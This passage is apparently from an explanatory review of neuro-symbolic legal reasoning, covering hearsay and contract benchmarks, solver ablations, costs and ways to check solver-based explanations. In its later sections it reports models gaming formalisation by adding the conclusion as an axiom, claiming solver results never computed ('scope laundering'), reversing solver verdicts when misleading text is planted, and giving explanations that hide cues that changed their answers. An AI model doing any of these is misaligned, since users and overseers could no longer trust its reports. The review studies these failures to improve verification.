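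On hearsay, the task the authors designed the method for, the full method averaged 75.9%, slightly below the 76.4% for chain of thought. All four OpenAI models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did better with the full method, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, both Gemini models and the three open models did better with chain of thought. Some of the differences were large. GPT-5 Mini scored 86.4% with the full method and 62.9% with chain of thought, while Qwen 3 scored 68.3% with the full method and 85.7% with chain of thought. Anyone choosing between the two would have to test them on the particular model.

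On trial eligibility, the gain over few-shot prompting was 3.6 points, but results varied by model. GPT-5 Mini gained 15.1 points, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 6.3.

These tasks all passed the authors' suitability test, unlike diagnosing respiratory infections, on which the method failed. The averages therefore cover only tasks that the authors chose because they expected the method to work on them.

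### How far to trust the 2026 averages

Sadowski and Chudziak tested the gain over few-shot prompting with a paired t-test on the 33 combinations of model and task. They report a p-value of 0.007, so a difference at least this large would arise 0.7% of the time if the methods were equally good. The test assumes the 33 differences are independent, but they aren't. Each model contributes three of them, several models come from the same family, and all eleven models answered the same items, so one oddly worded item can affect every model in the same way.

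A rough correction is to average each model's gains on the three tasks before testing, which leaves eleven observations. Recalculated this way from the published scores, the p-value is about 0.02 for the gain over few-shot prompting and about the same for the gain over chain of thought. This is reasonably good evidence of an overall gain on these tasks, but three tasks are too few to show how well the method would work on others. The separate gains on hearsay (p = 0.40) and trial eligibility (p = 0.10) were not statistically significant.

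Some statements in the paper's text conflict with its tables:

- The text gives a p-value of 0.008 for the scientific methods task, and a table gives 0.034. The scores for the individual models yield 0.034.
- The text says that three models did worse with the full method than with few-shot prompting when averaged over the tasks. By the table of scores, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Qwen 3 did. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third model named, gained 0.6 points.
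- The text lists Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that got worse on hearsay, with a loss of 7.0 points. It gained 4.1 points over few-shot prompting, and the loss of 7.0 is relative to chain of thought.

Readers can reproduce the averages from the tables, so the tables are safer to rely on. None of the discrepancies changes the overall result, but the first makes the result on the best task look more convincing than it is.

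All three reviewers for the *Semantic Web* journal asked Sadowski and Chudziak for major revisions. One pointed out that with so few items, a small change in predictions can greatly alter F1, and asked why the authors had left out stronger alternatives, such as models trained for each task and earlier neural-symbolic systems. The authors submitted a revised version, which the journal still listed as under review in August 2026.

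### What the solver contributes

Removing the solver in the 2026 study lowered average F1 by 9.7 points, to below that of few-shot prompting. Sadowski and Chudziak say this confirms that the solver makes a substantial difference even when the rule is simple. The per-task results suggest a narrower explanation.

The largest gap by far was on trial eligibility, where F1 was 74.5% with the solver and 54.6% without it. All eleven models did worse without the solver. Yet this is the rule with hardly any logic, since the verdict should just repeat the model's answer on FollowsFromPremise.

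A gap of 19.9 points is therefore very unlikely to come from difficulty in combining the conditions. More plausibly, the extra call led models to judge the case again and change their answers. The solver cannot do this, so it preserved the first answer. This is an inference, since the paper does not report how often the final verdicts contradicted the predicates.

The scores without a solver are further evidence of this. A program that accepted every eligibility statement would have an F1 of 66.7%, well above the models' average of 54.6%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 8.2%, which is what a model would get by accepting two of the 47 statements that follow from the criteria and rejecting everything else. The final call seems to have made some models answer "yes" very rarely. If so, part of the solver's apparent advantage comes from comparing it with a poor alternative, and different wording in the final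 prompt might have reduced that advantage.

On the scientific methods task, accuracy averaged 8.5 points higher with the solver than without it, but two models account for most of that gap. Without the solver, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 94.4% to 49.3%, and DeepSeek V3.2 from 93.3% to 65.8%. The average gap for the other nine models was 2.4 points. With complementary predicates, which add nothing to the rule's logic, accuracy was almost the same with the solver (86.9%) and without it (87.1%).

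On hearsay, which has the most conditions of the three rules, the solver made almost no difference to average accuracy, which was 75.9% with it and 75.2% without it. Seven of the eleven models did better without the solver. DeepSeek V3.2 again pulled down the average without the solver, scoring 48.1%. The other ten models averaged 78.0% without the solver and 75.8% with it.

Sadowski and Chudziak argue that small extraction errors accumulate and compound when the model also has to draw the conclusion. But the solver starts with the same extraction errors, so it can remove only the mistakes made in drawing the conclusion.

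Solvers help more when the reasoning itself is hard. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) found that they help with constraint satisfaction problems that need repeated backtracking. In a seating plan, for example, placing one guest may require moving several others. Applying the hearsay rule requires no such search. Solvers also don't always improve formal reasoning. In *Know Your Limits*, Gilpin (2026) found that five models classifying contract clauses were most accurate when they did the formal reasoning themselves instead of writing code for a solver.

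### Tests on newer models

*Confidently Wrong* reports the closest thing to an independent test on 2026 models, although its authors all work for Aethis, which develops a system of this kind. A model reads each text and fills in a set of fields, and a solver applies a precompiled rule to them. In the comparison condition, the same model answers directly, given the rule and LegalBench's solved examples. The table gives the number of correct verdicts.

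| Task | Model | Direct answer | Extraction and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay (94 items) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 85 |
| Hearsay (94 items) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 78 | 81 |
| Personal jurisdiction (50 items) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 49 |
| Personal jurisdiction (50 items) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 49 |

The improvement on hearsay was large for Sonnet but only three items for Opus, the stronger model. It may also be inflated, because the company's staff refined their guidance on hearsay using the full test set before they set half of it aside for the final evaluation. The system got 45 of the 47 items (96%) right in the reserved half, which implies 40 of 47 (85%) in the other half if the reserved-half and full-set scores come from the same run.

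The experiment also doesn't test the same guidance without the solver. This matters because better instructions alone can produce a gain of about this size, as they did in Zha and colleagues' hearsay test, although the rule in that test was also tuned on the test items.

On 949 reserved items from nine LegalBench tasks, only the system was right on 44 items and only Sonnet was right on 15, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But the company had chosen three of the tasks, including hearsay, because they suited its method. On the other six, which it picked at random, the split was 22 to 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. Against Opus 4.7, the split was 26 to 13, a borderline result. Most of the random tasks involve questions about a single clause, so the solver has little to do.

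A badly chosen baseline can make a method look better than it is. On a task about clauses in which a company promises not to sue, GPT-5.4 got 83 of 154 items right with LegalBench's solved examples, because it answered "yes" almost every time. Without them, it got 143 right. The system with the solver got 150 right, so removing the examples from the baseline cut the system's lead from 67 items to seven.

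*Confidently Wrong* also tested rules with nested exceptions, where a solver should be most useful. One invented law requires spacecraft crew to have 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 cases right. It always rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, apparently treating the 1,000-hour exemption as dependent on age.

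A month later, with the same prompt and the same model name, it got 67 right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. On a set of insurance cases with a chain of five exceptions, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 all had perfect scores in April. The solver also had perfect scores throughout, but this was almost guaranteed because the same formal rules supplied the answer key and the solver received the facts as ready-made fields. By spring 2026, the strongest models could match a solver on many nested rules when someone else had extracted the facts.

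They did not match it everywhere. On 20 harder insurance cases, Opus 4.7 got 18 right, and GPT-5.4 got 19 at its default setting and all 20 with a little reasoning switched on. Prompting was less dependable. When a new prompt warned Opus 4.6 about exceptions and told it to consider each one separately, its score on the spacecraft cases dropped from 61 to 44, because it began granting exemptions to people who did not qualify.

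If one condition of the comparison runs in March and another in April, the difference in their results may come from an unannounced update to the model. It is best to run all the conditions within a few days, record the exact model version, and repeat the whole comparison from time to time.

### Cost

Structured decomposition makes two model calls for every text, while few-shot prompting makes one. Sadowski and Chudziak do not report the cost or duration of the calls, an omission a reviewer also noted. The calls also differ in length, because the method has to send its definitions with each text and the model has to write a reason for every item and predicate.

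*Confidently Wrong* reports that a direct answer from GPT-5.4 costs about two cents and takes two to five seconds, while the solver costs almost nothing and takes less than a millisecond. That comparison leaves out extraction. When cases are written in prose, as hearsay items are, a model still has to read each one, which accounts for nearly all of the running cost. The solver saves money when facts such as a customer's age or the value of a contract are already in a database.

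Writing the rule is a separate expense that recurs only when the rule changes. *Text2NGAC* (2026) uses several models to turn written access policies into formal rules about who may use which resources. It reports that a run on one of its four datasets took about 45 minutes and cost about $8. Paying an expert to check the result will usually cost far more. Sadowski and Chudziak wrote their definitions by hand and did not measure the effort.

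Errors matter more than these costs when there are only a few hundred texts. With millions of texts, a second call with long instructions could at least double the bill, and a gain of one or two points in accuracy might not justify that. The written record may still be worth paying for if someone will read it.

### Consistency when the wording changes

A method can be accurate on a fixed test and still give different verdicts when the same facts are reworded. Kim and colleagues found this instability in quick answers to legal questions. Sadowski and Chudziak did not reword the test items in either of their studies, so their scores do not show whether structured decomposition reduces the instability. The solver cannot rule it out, because new wording may change the predicates.

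The most relevant measurements concern formalisation. When *Text2NGAC* tested its system on reworded policies, accuracy fell by 7.9 points. The test had only 38 items, so the true drop could be from zero to about 20 points. Some of the measured drop may also have come from the test itself, because the solved examples in the prompts and the answer key both followed the original wording.

*Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) found that rewording a mathematical statement changed how well GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated it into formal language, even when the meaning stayed very close. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) found the same problem in newer models when they translated proofs into a language that a computer can check. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of fully correct translations ranged from 17.2%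 to 22.5% on one set of problems, depending on the style of the text, and no style was best for every model.

In all these systems, the model writes the formal rules or statements. Structured decomposition instead keeps the formula fixed, so new wording can affect only which items the model finds and how it judges the predicates. That should reduce variation, though a changed judgment on one predicate is enough to reverse a verdict of "hearsay".

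An evaluation should measure consistency separately from correctness. *LTLGuard* (2026), which translates engineering requirements into logic, counts a system as robust if reworded versions of a requirement produce the same formula, whether or not that formula is correct. On one group of requirements, the basic model scored two out of three for consistency even though all its translations were wrong.

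For hearsay, a tester could write four or five versions of each item without changing the facts. Martin might "smile and nod" in one and "answer with a nod and a smile" in another. A lawyer should confirm that the versions are equivalent, because a small edit, such as dropping the officer's question, could change the right answer. The tester would then run every version through each method and count how often the verdicts match and how often they are correct.

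Structured decomposition also lets the tester compare the predicates. If OutOfCourt never changes but ProvesTruth often does, the description of ProvesTruth needs revising. Some items will keep the same verdict while their predicates change, particularly those that are not hearsay for more than one reason. Comparing only the verdicts would miss these items, even though the model has explained the same facts in two different ways.

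## Checking an explanation produced with a solver

Producing an explanation with a solver takes three steps. For Martin's nod, the model first turns the text into formal statements, for example that he nodded out of court. The solver then derives "hearsay" from those statements and the rule. Finally, a model or a program writes the result in prose, such as "The nod is hearsay because a party is using it to prove that Martin punched James." Many readers see only that last sentence. If the solver really ran, the verdict is guaranteed to follow from the formal statements, but the statements may not match the text and the prose may not match the verdict.

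Structured decomposition also records a reason beside each predicate. Sadowski and Chudziak sensibly suggest that an incoherent reason should alert a reviewer to a possible error. A coherent reason is much weaker evidence that the judgment is right, because language models can write a plausible case for almost any answer. In the 2026 paper's list of the parts of each judgment, the reason comes after the items and the true or false value. A model that fills them in that order writes the reason too late to affect the value, and even a reason written first might only defend an answer the model had already reached. A reviewer should check the reason against the text and should not assume that it describes how the model reached its judgment.

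### From the text to formal statements

A formal statement can be well formed, and even provable, without meaning the same thing as the original text. This often happens when models translate mathematics into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reviewed 145 rejected translations from seven systems and classified 132 of them as real translation errors. Many were plain mistakes, such as statements that are true whatever the facts or assumptions that cannot all be true, both of which Lean accepts.

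Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models exploit this gap. They gave 303 short logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion, to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The model had to translate the premises into axioms, statements that a proof may take as given, and the conclusion into a theorem. It then tried to prove the theorem or its negation in Lean, and answered "uncertain" if it could prove neither. The models had no standard vocabulary, so they had to invent every predicate.

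The study counts an error as gaming, regardless of intent, if it lets a proof succeed where a faithful formalisation would have failed. The table gives the main types of error, with invented examples for Martin's nod.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | A statement has the wrong connective, negation, quantifier, predicate or item | The officer nodded to Martin |
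| Fabrication | The model adds a fact that the text does not contain, or adds the conclusion itself | The nod is hearsay |
| Omission | The model leaves out a premise or a condition | Nothing about why a party offers the nod |
| Contradiction | The statements cannot all be true | Martin nodded in court and out of court |

In the first part of the experiment, each model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof in a single response. Some prompts let the model choose the verdict. Others told it to prove a particular verdict, right or wrong, and some of these included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. The models usually reported failure when they could not prove the assigned verdict. When they chose freely, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct.

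The hint did have some effect. Among the wrong answers that came with a working proof, 17 of 49 relied on an unfaithful formalisation when the prompt contained the hint, compared with 12 of 75 when it did not. Claude Opus 4.5 made these classifications, and there is reason to doubt some of them. It judged the formalisation faithful in the other 95 cases, but a valid proof from a faithful formalisation can give a wrong answer only if the problem is ambiguous or faulty. Some of the problems were bad, and the judge also missed some errors. The researchers checked 50 of the classifications themselves and found six errors that the judge had missed, as well as some false alarms.

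The second part split formalisation and proof between two calls. The first wrote the axioms and the theorem. The second received these along with the original problem and had to supply a proof without changing the axioms or the theorem. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues left out two of these because the problems were faulty and classified the other 105. In 59 cases the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In 17 it was general knowledge that the premises did not contain, in 13 the model had invented it, and in 12 it contradicted the other axioms, which makes anything provable.

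DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its errors came earlier, when it mistranslated premises, and the later steps were consistent with the mistranslation.

The setup probably encouraged the additions. In the second call, the model had to finish a proof that was often impossible, and it could not send back a poor formalisation. Of the 88 problems in which GPT-5 added axioms, 73 had additions in some runs and not in others, and the runs with additions took more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31). This is consistent with GPT-5 adding axioms after earlier attempts had failed.

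One problem shows how both models went wrong. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. Deriving the conclusion requires a rule that whoever won the most medals in a city won the most at the Games held there. GPT-5 faithfully translated the premise as a claim about a place, couldn't derive the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom, but still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the Games, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning trace includes the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Its proof was valid and its answer, "true", matched the answer key, but the formalisation was unfaithful, and the judge did not detect the change.

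Structured decomposition prevents some of these errors. Its formula is fixed and the program accepts only values for the listed predicates, so a model cannot add "the nod is hearsay" as a fact. But the model can still mark a predicate true when nothing in the text supports it. The rule for trial eligibility offers almost no protection, since marking FollowsFromPremise true in effect gives the solver the conclusion as a premise.

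### From formal statements to the verdict

The logical guarantee holds only if someone runs the solver. *Know Your Limits*, Gilpin and colleagues' study of contract clauses, examined what happens when a model does the formal reasoning itself.

Gilpin and colleagues started from ContractNLI, a dataset based on 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a passage from a contract with a claim, and the model must decide whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The original labels reflect how people normally read contracts. Gilpin and colleagues relabelled 400 items by a strict logical test. A passage entails a claim if the passage and the claim's negation cannot both be true, and contradicts it if the passage and the claim cannot both be true. This changed 109 labels, 89 of them to "neutral". They then added slightly altered claims, bringing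 the total to 610.

They tested five models in four conditions. In the first, the model saw the labelling guidelines and answered. In the second, it saw the longer prompt for formal reasoning but still answered directly. In the third, it translated the passage and the claim into logic and classified them itself. In the fourth, Z3, a widely used SMT solver, classified them using the model's formulas. The table gives accuracy in percent.

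| Model | Guidelines | Longer prompt | Model reasons over formulas | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

All five models scored higher when they did the reasoning over the formulas than when Z3 did it. Much of the difference seems to come from broken code, because the models also had to write the Python programs that passed the formulas to Z3. After three rounds of repairs, 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs and 6.1% of GPT-OSS's were still unusable, and the accuracy figures appear to count these as errors. Among the GPT-OSS programs that worked, about 64% gave the right label, almost the same as the model's own 65.3% on the full set.

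Claude's scores are harder to interpret because the paper's accuracy table and its breakdown of misclassifications disagree. None of Claude's programs were unusable, so the solver's accuracy of 74.5% implies that 25.5% of its labels were wrong. The breakdown lists only 12.0% as misclassified, compared with 19.8% for Claude's own reasoning. Claude therefore beat the solver by 8.5 points in the accuracy table but did worse by 7.8 points in the breakdown. The comparison can't show that a strong model is better off without a solver.

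According to the paper, the prompt told the model to classify each item by running the solver. The more important finding is that models often answered "entailment" or "contradiction", but the code gave "neutral" when it was run. Gilpin and colleagues use the term "scope laundering" for reporting a formal result without carrying out the formal reasoning. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Without invalid inputs, Qwen's rate was 28.6%.

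These rates measure disagreement with the solver, which is only indirect evidence of how a model reasoned. They would count a model that worked through the formulas but made a mistake, and miss one that guessed and happened to agree with the solver. The prompt may also have contributed, because a model that couldn't execute code could not have followed it. The opposite failure, in which the solver correctly found an entailment or contradiction and the model did not, was much rarer, at 0.7% for GPT-OSS and 4.4% for Claude.

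A model's statement that a solver produced its answer is poor evidence that one did. In structured decomposition, an ordinary program calls the solver and collects the result, so the model can't make it up. The risk of a made-up result is greater with a chat assistant that can choose whether to use a solver.

### Strict logic and the reading of contracts

Some items that Gilpin and colleagues relabelled show why a lawyer might want strict logic. In one, the passage allows the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the claim is that the recipient may use it only for the purposes stated in the agreement. The strict label is "neutral", because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure, and a careful lawyer would want to know about that gap.

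Other labels are hard to defend as readings of a contract. One passage covers everything a party discloses, whatever form the disclosure or its record takes. The claim is that confidential information may include things said aloud. This is also "neutral" under the strict test, because it depends on the unstated assumption that speech is a form of disclosure, though few lawyers would hesitate to assume that.

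The strict labels also rely on assumptions. In one item, the recipient must return all tangible information on request, and the claim that the recipient may keep some of it is labeled a contradiction. That label is correct only if a duty to return everything rules out permission to keep anything. Under the guidelines, "must disclose" likewise entails "may disclose". Both assumptions are reasonable, but first-order logic does not include them, so people still had to decide how much legal background to allow. The two annotators agreed on 81.0% of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a claim was entailed or neutral.

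The experiment's prompt instructed the models to write background assumptions about contracts into their formulas, but the annotation guidelines instructed annotators to ignore legal knowledge and common business practice. A model could therefore lose marks for following the prompt well.

Strict logic therefore seems to be the wrong standard for deciding what a contract means, since courts read clauses in light of their context and purpose. It is more useful for finding the assumptions a reading depends on. Gilpin and colleagues propose using a solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change "neutral" to another verdict, and then asking a lawyer to accept or reject them. The lawyer would readily accept that speech is a form of disclosure, and the explanation would then include that assumption. The lawyer would have to check the contract again to answer the question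 about the purpose of the disclosure.

### From the verdict to the prose

A model that receives a correct verdict can still report it incorrectly. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested this reporting step alone. They used Z3 to decide whether small logical formulas could be satisfied and checked each verdict independently. Five open models then had to tell a user what the verdict meant. They explained in the prompt that "unsatisfiable" meant that the property being checked held and "satisfiable" meant that it did not, so the model only had to repeat the verdict and state the matching conclusion.

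With a neutral prompt, the models did this almost perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B reversed 4 of 240 conclusions, and the other models reversed none.

The researchers then put misleading text into the formula or into a note beside it. The models reversed the conclusion in 61% of 480 trials. A warning that this material was untrusted and that the solver's verdict was authoritative lowered the rate to 14%. Misleading text written to counter the warning raised the rate to 22% in one version and 43% in another. In a separate test, a user claimed to have worked out the opposite answer by hand. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model contradicted the solver.

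| Model | User claims the opposite | Misleading text | Misleading text with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 0 | 91 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 | 81 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 54 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | timed out | 53 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23 | 28 | 1 |

The model that never gave in to the user was the most easily misled by planted text, so a test of one kind of pressure can't predict how a model will respond to the other.

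In 57% of the reversals, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then stated the wrong conclusion. A program that compared only the repeated verdict with the solver's output would miss all of these. Huang and Deng prove that a check can catch every reversal only if it can compute the right conclusion from the verdict. Such a program could also print that conclusion directly, which would make reversals impossible.

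The percentages are unlikely to hold for the best current models, because the largest model in the test had 20 billion parameters. The formulas were artificial, and someone had to plant the misleading text. But systems used in legal work do read material from people with an interest in the outcome, such as the parties' letters and contracts. The test also counted only reversed conclusions. A model could correctly report that Martin's nod is hearsay, give a reason that matches none of the predicates, and still be counted as correct.

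For a short rule, a template can avoid the problem. It might print "Statement: yes. Out of court: yes. Offered to prove its truth: yes. Verdict: hearsay." This is clumsy, but every word comes from the stored values. If users want fluent prose, the system can show it beneath the template so they can compare the two.

### Comparing statements and proving both verdicts

The check that takes the least work is to compare the formal statements the solver used with those the first stage produced. A program can compare them line by line, and this comparison is how Kim and colleagues caught GPT-5's extra axioms. It cannot detect errors in the original translation, so it missed DeepSeek-R1's translation errors. In structured decomposition, the program should save the formula and the predicate values as soon as it has them and confirm that the solver received exactly those.

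The next check is to try to prove both verdicts. A consistent set of statements can support at most one of them, so if both proofs succeed, either the model formalised the text differently each time or the premises contradict each other. Kim and colleagues ran this check by telling the models to prove each problem true and, separately, to prove it false. On FOLIO, one of their two datasets, both proofs succeeded 32 times, counting each model and prompt separately. In 28 of those cases, the problem itself was faulty. One problem, for example, had premises that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. The check can therefore also find defects in a rule or a source text. It misses a mistranslation that supports only the wrong verdict, because only one proof then succeeds.

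A related test checks directly for assumptions that cannot all be true. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a contradiction that only this test detected. But 21 of the test's 39 alerts across three datasets were false alarms, so someone has to review each alert.

The hearsay formula needs a different version of the test, because it can prove only "hearsay". A tester could ask the model, in separate calls, to make the best case for each verdict by filling in the predicates. If both cases look defensible, a person should decide the predicates on which they differ. For Arthur's remark, that would probably be ProvesTruth.

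### Translating back

A reviewer who can't read logic can ask a model to translate the formal statements back into ordinary language. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, automated this check for 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. One model call translates a rule into a formula. A second call translates the formula into English without access to the original rule, and a third translates that English into a second formula. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent, meaning that every possible set of facts satisfies both or neither.

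Without repairs, the two formulas were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they differed, the system asked a model which translation was wrong and redid that one. This raised the share to between 78.9% and 85.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each diagnosed their own errors, and to 90.7% on traffic rules and 94.7% on wildlife rules when Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's.

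The model's diagnosis depended on the prompt. When instructed to check the translations in order and stop at the first failure, GPT-5.2 attributed the error to the first translation in 84% of the traffic cases that the researchers re-examined. Without that instruction, it did so in only 9%. A reviewer should check a model's account of where an error lies before relying on it.

Passing the equivalence test is useful but limited evidence that a formalisation is faithful. Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate, small language model compare each original rule with its back-translation. The model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that passed the equivalence test and 29% of those that failed. These figures are rough because the small model makes mistakes on legal text.

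The main weakness is that an error can pass through every translation undetected. Suppose the first formula for hearsay leaves out the condition that the statement was made out of court. The English version will then describe hearsay as any statement that a party offers to prove its truth. The second formula will match the first, and the solver will correctly report that they are equivalent. Someone still has to compare the English version with the original rule.

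In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) have a model make that comparison clause by clause, in both directions. Their system translates descriptions of what Java code should do and runs the code to test each translation. With one fairly small model, the system raised the share of returned translations that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset. The comparison alone is less reliable. In their worked example, it gave two of the four faulty translations a perfect score of 1.0. One of those two failed when a program inserted an empty value into a list, a case that neither the original description nor the back-translation mentioned.

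Using a different model for each translation may not solve this. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes that different models tend to make the same errors, so agreement between them can be misleading. It proposes formalising the text in two languages whose structures differ so much that a model can't simply carry a mistake over from one to the other.

In the Texas study, 26 rules still failed after every kind of repair. Exceptions were one cause, because the back-translation sometimes turned a clause that suspends a duty into a positive statement, and the next formula then meant the opposite. Other causes were nested conditions, numerical limits that depended on something else, and concepts missing from the available vocabulary.

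In structured decomposition, the rule has to be checked this way only once, but the predicate values have to be checked for every text. A model could write a short summary of the case from only the items and the values. If ProvesTruth had been wrongly marked true for Arthur's remark, the summary would describe a party as wanting to prove that Mary robbed the bank. A reader could see the mistake without knowing any logic, but only if the predicate's description makes clear which claim the predicate concerns.

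### Showing the solver's own output

The last check is to show the user the formula and facts the solver received and the verdict it returned, copied by a program rather than retyped by a model. This exposes scope laundering, because there is no output to show if the solver never ran, and it lets the user spot a reversed conclusion. It does not help with a mistranslated premise, which will look as official as the rest of the output.

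An explanation is also of little use if nobody can read it. Five hearsay predicates fit on a few lines, but the vocabulary for the Texas rules contained close to 200, and Amrollahi and colleagues consider checking by hand impractical at that scale.

A system could pass all of these checks and still give an unfaithful explanation. The invented model that labels every item involving a police officer as hearsay would pass them on Martin's nod, because the values it filled in to match its answer would happen to be correct. The checks test only whether the formal statements mean the same as the text. To find out whether the model used the stated conditions, a tester has to change the case and see how the model's answers change, as with reasoning written without a solver.

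### How well people find the errors

Sadowski and Chudziak argue that reviewers can use the saved items, predicates and reasons to find where the model interpreted the text. The layout of the record makes this plausible, but it would take a study of reviewers to show whether they catch more mistakes with it.

For *AuXSpec* (2026), a reviewer compared 300 formal specifications for computer programs with their plain-language descriptions, without help from a model. The study confirmed errors in 22 of them. The review found 21, and an attempted proof found the other. In 14 of the 22, the error was in the specification itself, and review and proof both detected it in only three of these. People can evidently find mistakes that formal tools miss, so it is worth using both. But this reviewer could read Lean, which most lawyers can't, and the study did not compare reviewing with and without a written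 record. Its total also leaves out any errors that both methods missed.

A formal record could make reviewers less careful. Gilpin and colleagues warn that users may treat symbolic output as infallible because it looks formal, although its correctness depends on the translation. Huang and Deng recommend that people spend their time checking the formalisation, because they gain nothing by rechecking a verdict that a program has already checked. For hearsay, that means reading the item and judging the purpose of the evidence before looking at the model's value for ProvesTruth.

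A direct test would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter could take hearsay items for which lawyers have agreed on every predicate, and plant an error in half of the records. Some reviewers would see only the verdict, others the verdict and the predicate values, and others the model's reasons as well. The experimenter would count the planted errors each group found, the correct values it challenged, and the time it took. Comparing the groups with and without the reasons would be particularly informative, because a persuasive reason for a wrong value might lead a reviewer to drop a correct objection.

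## Testing whether the stated rule decides the model's answer

A model that labels Martin's nod "hearsay" and marks all five predicates correctly may have applied the rule, responded to the mention of a police officer, or reproduced an answer from its training data, which could include LegalBench because it has been public since 2023. The record would look the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a tester needs an example where they would lead to different answers, and usually has to make one by changing something and running the model again.

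Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the general logic. Some changes to a prompt should not affect the answer, others should change it predictably, and a model's behaviour should match its own description of that behaviour. A single answer is not enough to check any of this.

Two papers from 2023 introduced most of the tests in use today. Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by making the labels of the solved examples follow a pattern. The cues changed models' answers on hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations did not mention them. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short, inserted mistakes into or paraphrased the chains of thought of Claude models, and checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

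### Five tests for a hearsay item

The hearsay examples here are illustrations, not experimental results.

The most direct test is to change the value of one stated predicate in the model's finished record, then ask for the verdict again with the original text still in the prompt.

| Item | Model's record | Edit | Correct verdict after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's nod | All five predicates true | OutOfCourt becomes false | Not hearsay |
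| Arthur's remark | Only ProvesTruth false | ProvesTruth becomes true | Hearsay |
| A man opens his umbrella | IsStatement, HasAssertion and ProvesTruth false | IsStatement becomes true | Still not hearsay |

Sometimes the correct verdict stays the same after a case is edited. In the cases constructed for *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), 53.0% of the edits that changed a condition left the decision as it was. A tester therefore has to work out the right verdict for each edit before running the model.

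If the verdicts change to match the edits, the model can derive its answer from a record and does so when given one. This doesn't show how it originally chose the values. If the verdict on Martin's nod stays "hearsay", the model has probably used the text, which places him at the scene. That could be a reasonable response to an obvious mistake in the record, so the tester should also run the edited record without the text. A model that follows the edit only when the text is missing can combine the conditions but doesn't rely on its record when the text is available.

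This test is pointless when a solver computes the answer, because the program always follows the values. The tester has to edit the text instead, for example so that the nod happens on the witness stand at the current trial. OutOfCourt should then become false, and the description of the gesture should stay the same.

Another test changes the rule and keeps the facts. The tester adds an invented exception, such as "a gesture is never hearsay", and tells the model to apply it even though it differs from the law. Martin's nod should now be "not hearsay", while a version in which he answers "yes" aloud should still be "hearsay". The spoken version helps detect a model that reverses its answer when a rule looks unusual. A model that gets both versions right is responding to the wording of the rule, whereas one that still calls the nod hearsay is probably relying on what it learned in training,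 even if its explanation quotes the new exception. A pass shows only that this exception affected the answer, so the tester has to vary each of the other conditions separately.

The tester can also change a fact that the rule ignores. Replacing the officer with a neighbour should leave every predicate and the verdict unchanged. The invented model that labels anything involving a police officer as hearsay would fail this test. A failure shows that something outside the stated rule affects the answer, but a pass rules out only the influence of the fact that was changed. Answers can vary by chance, so the tester needs to run each version several times.

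In a hint test, the tester adds a sentence such as "A law professor believes this is not hearsay" and keeps only the items on which the model switches to the suggested answer, because the others provide no evidence about the explanation. The explanation should mention the professor. If it contains only the argument that a nod isn't an assertion, it omits what changed the answer. An explanation that mentions the professor includes one influence on the answer, but the rest of it may still be inaccurate.

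Finally, the tester can ask the model to state its rule, such as when it treats a remark about someone's knowledge as offered to prove that the remark is true, and then test the model on new cases. If its answers match the rule, the rule can be used to predict the model's answers, although a different rule might fit those cases equally well. If they don't match, the model either departs from its rule or misjudges the facts that the rule depends on. Asking the model about those facts separately helps to tell which.

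### Editing the model's record

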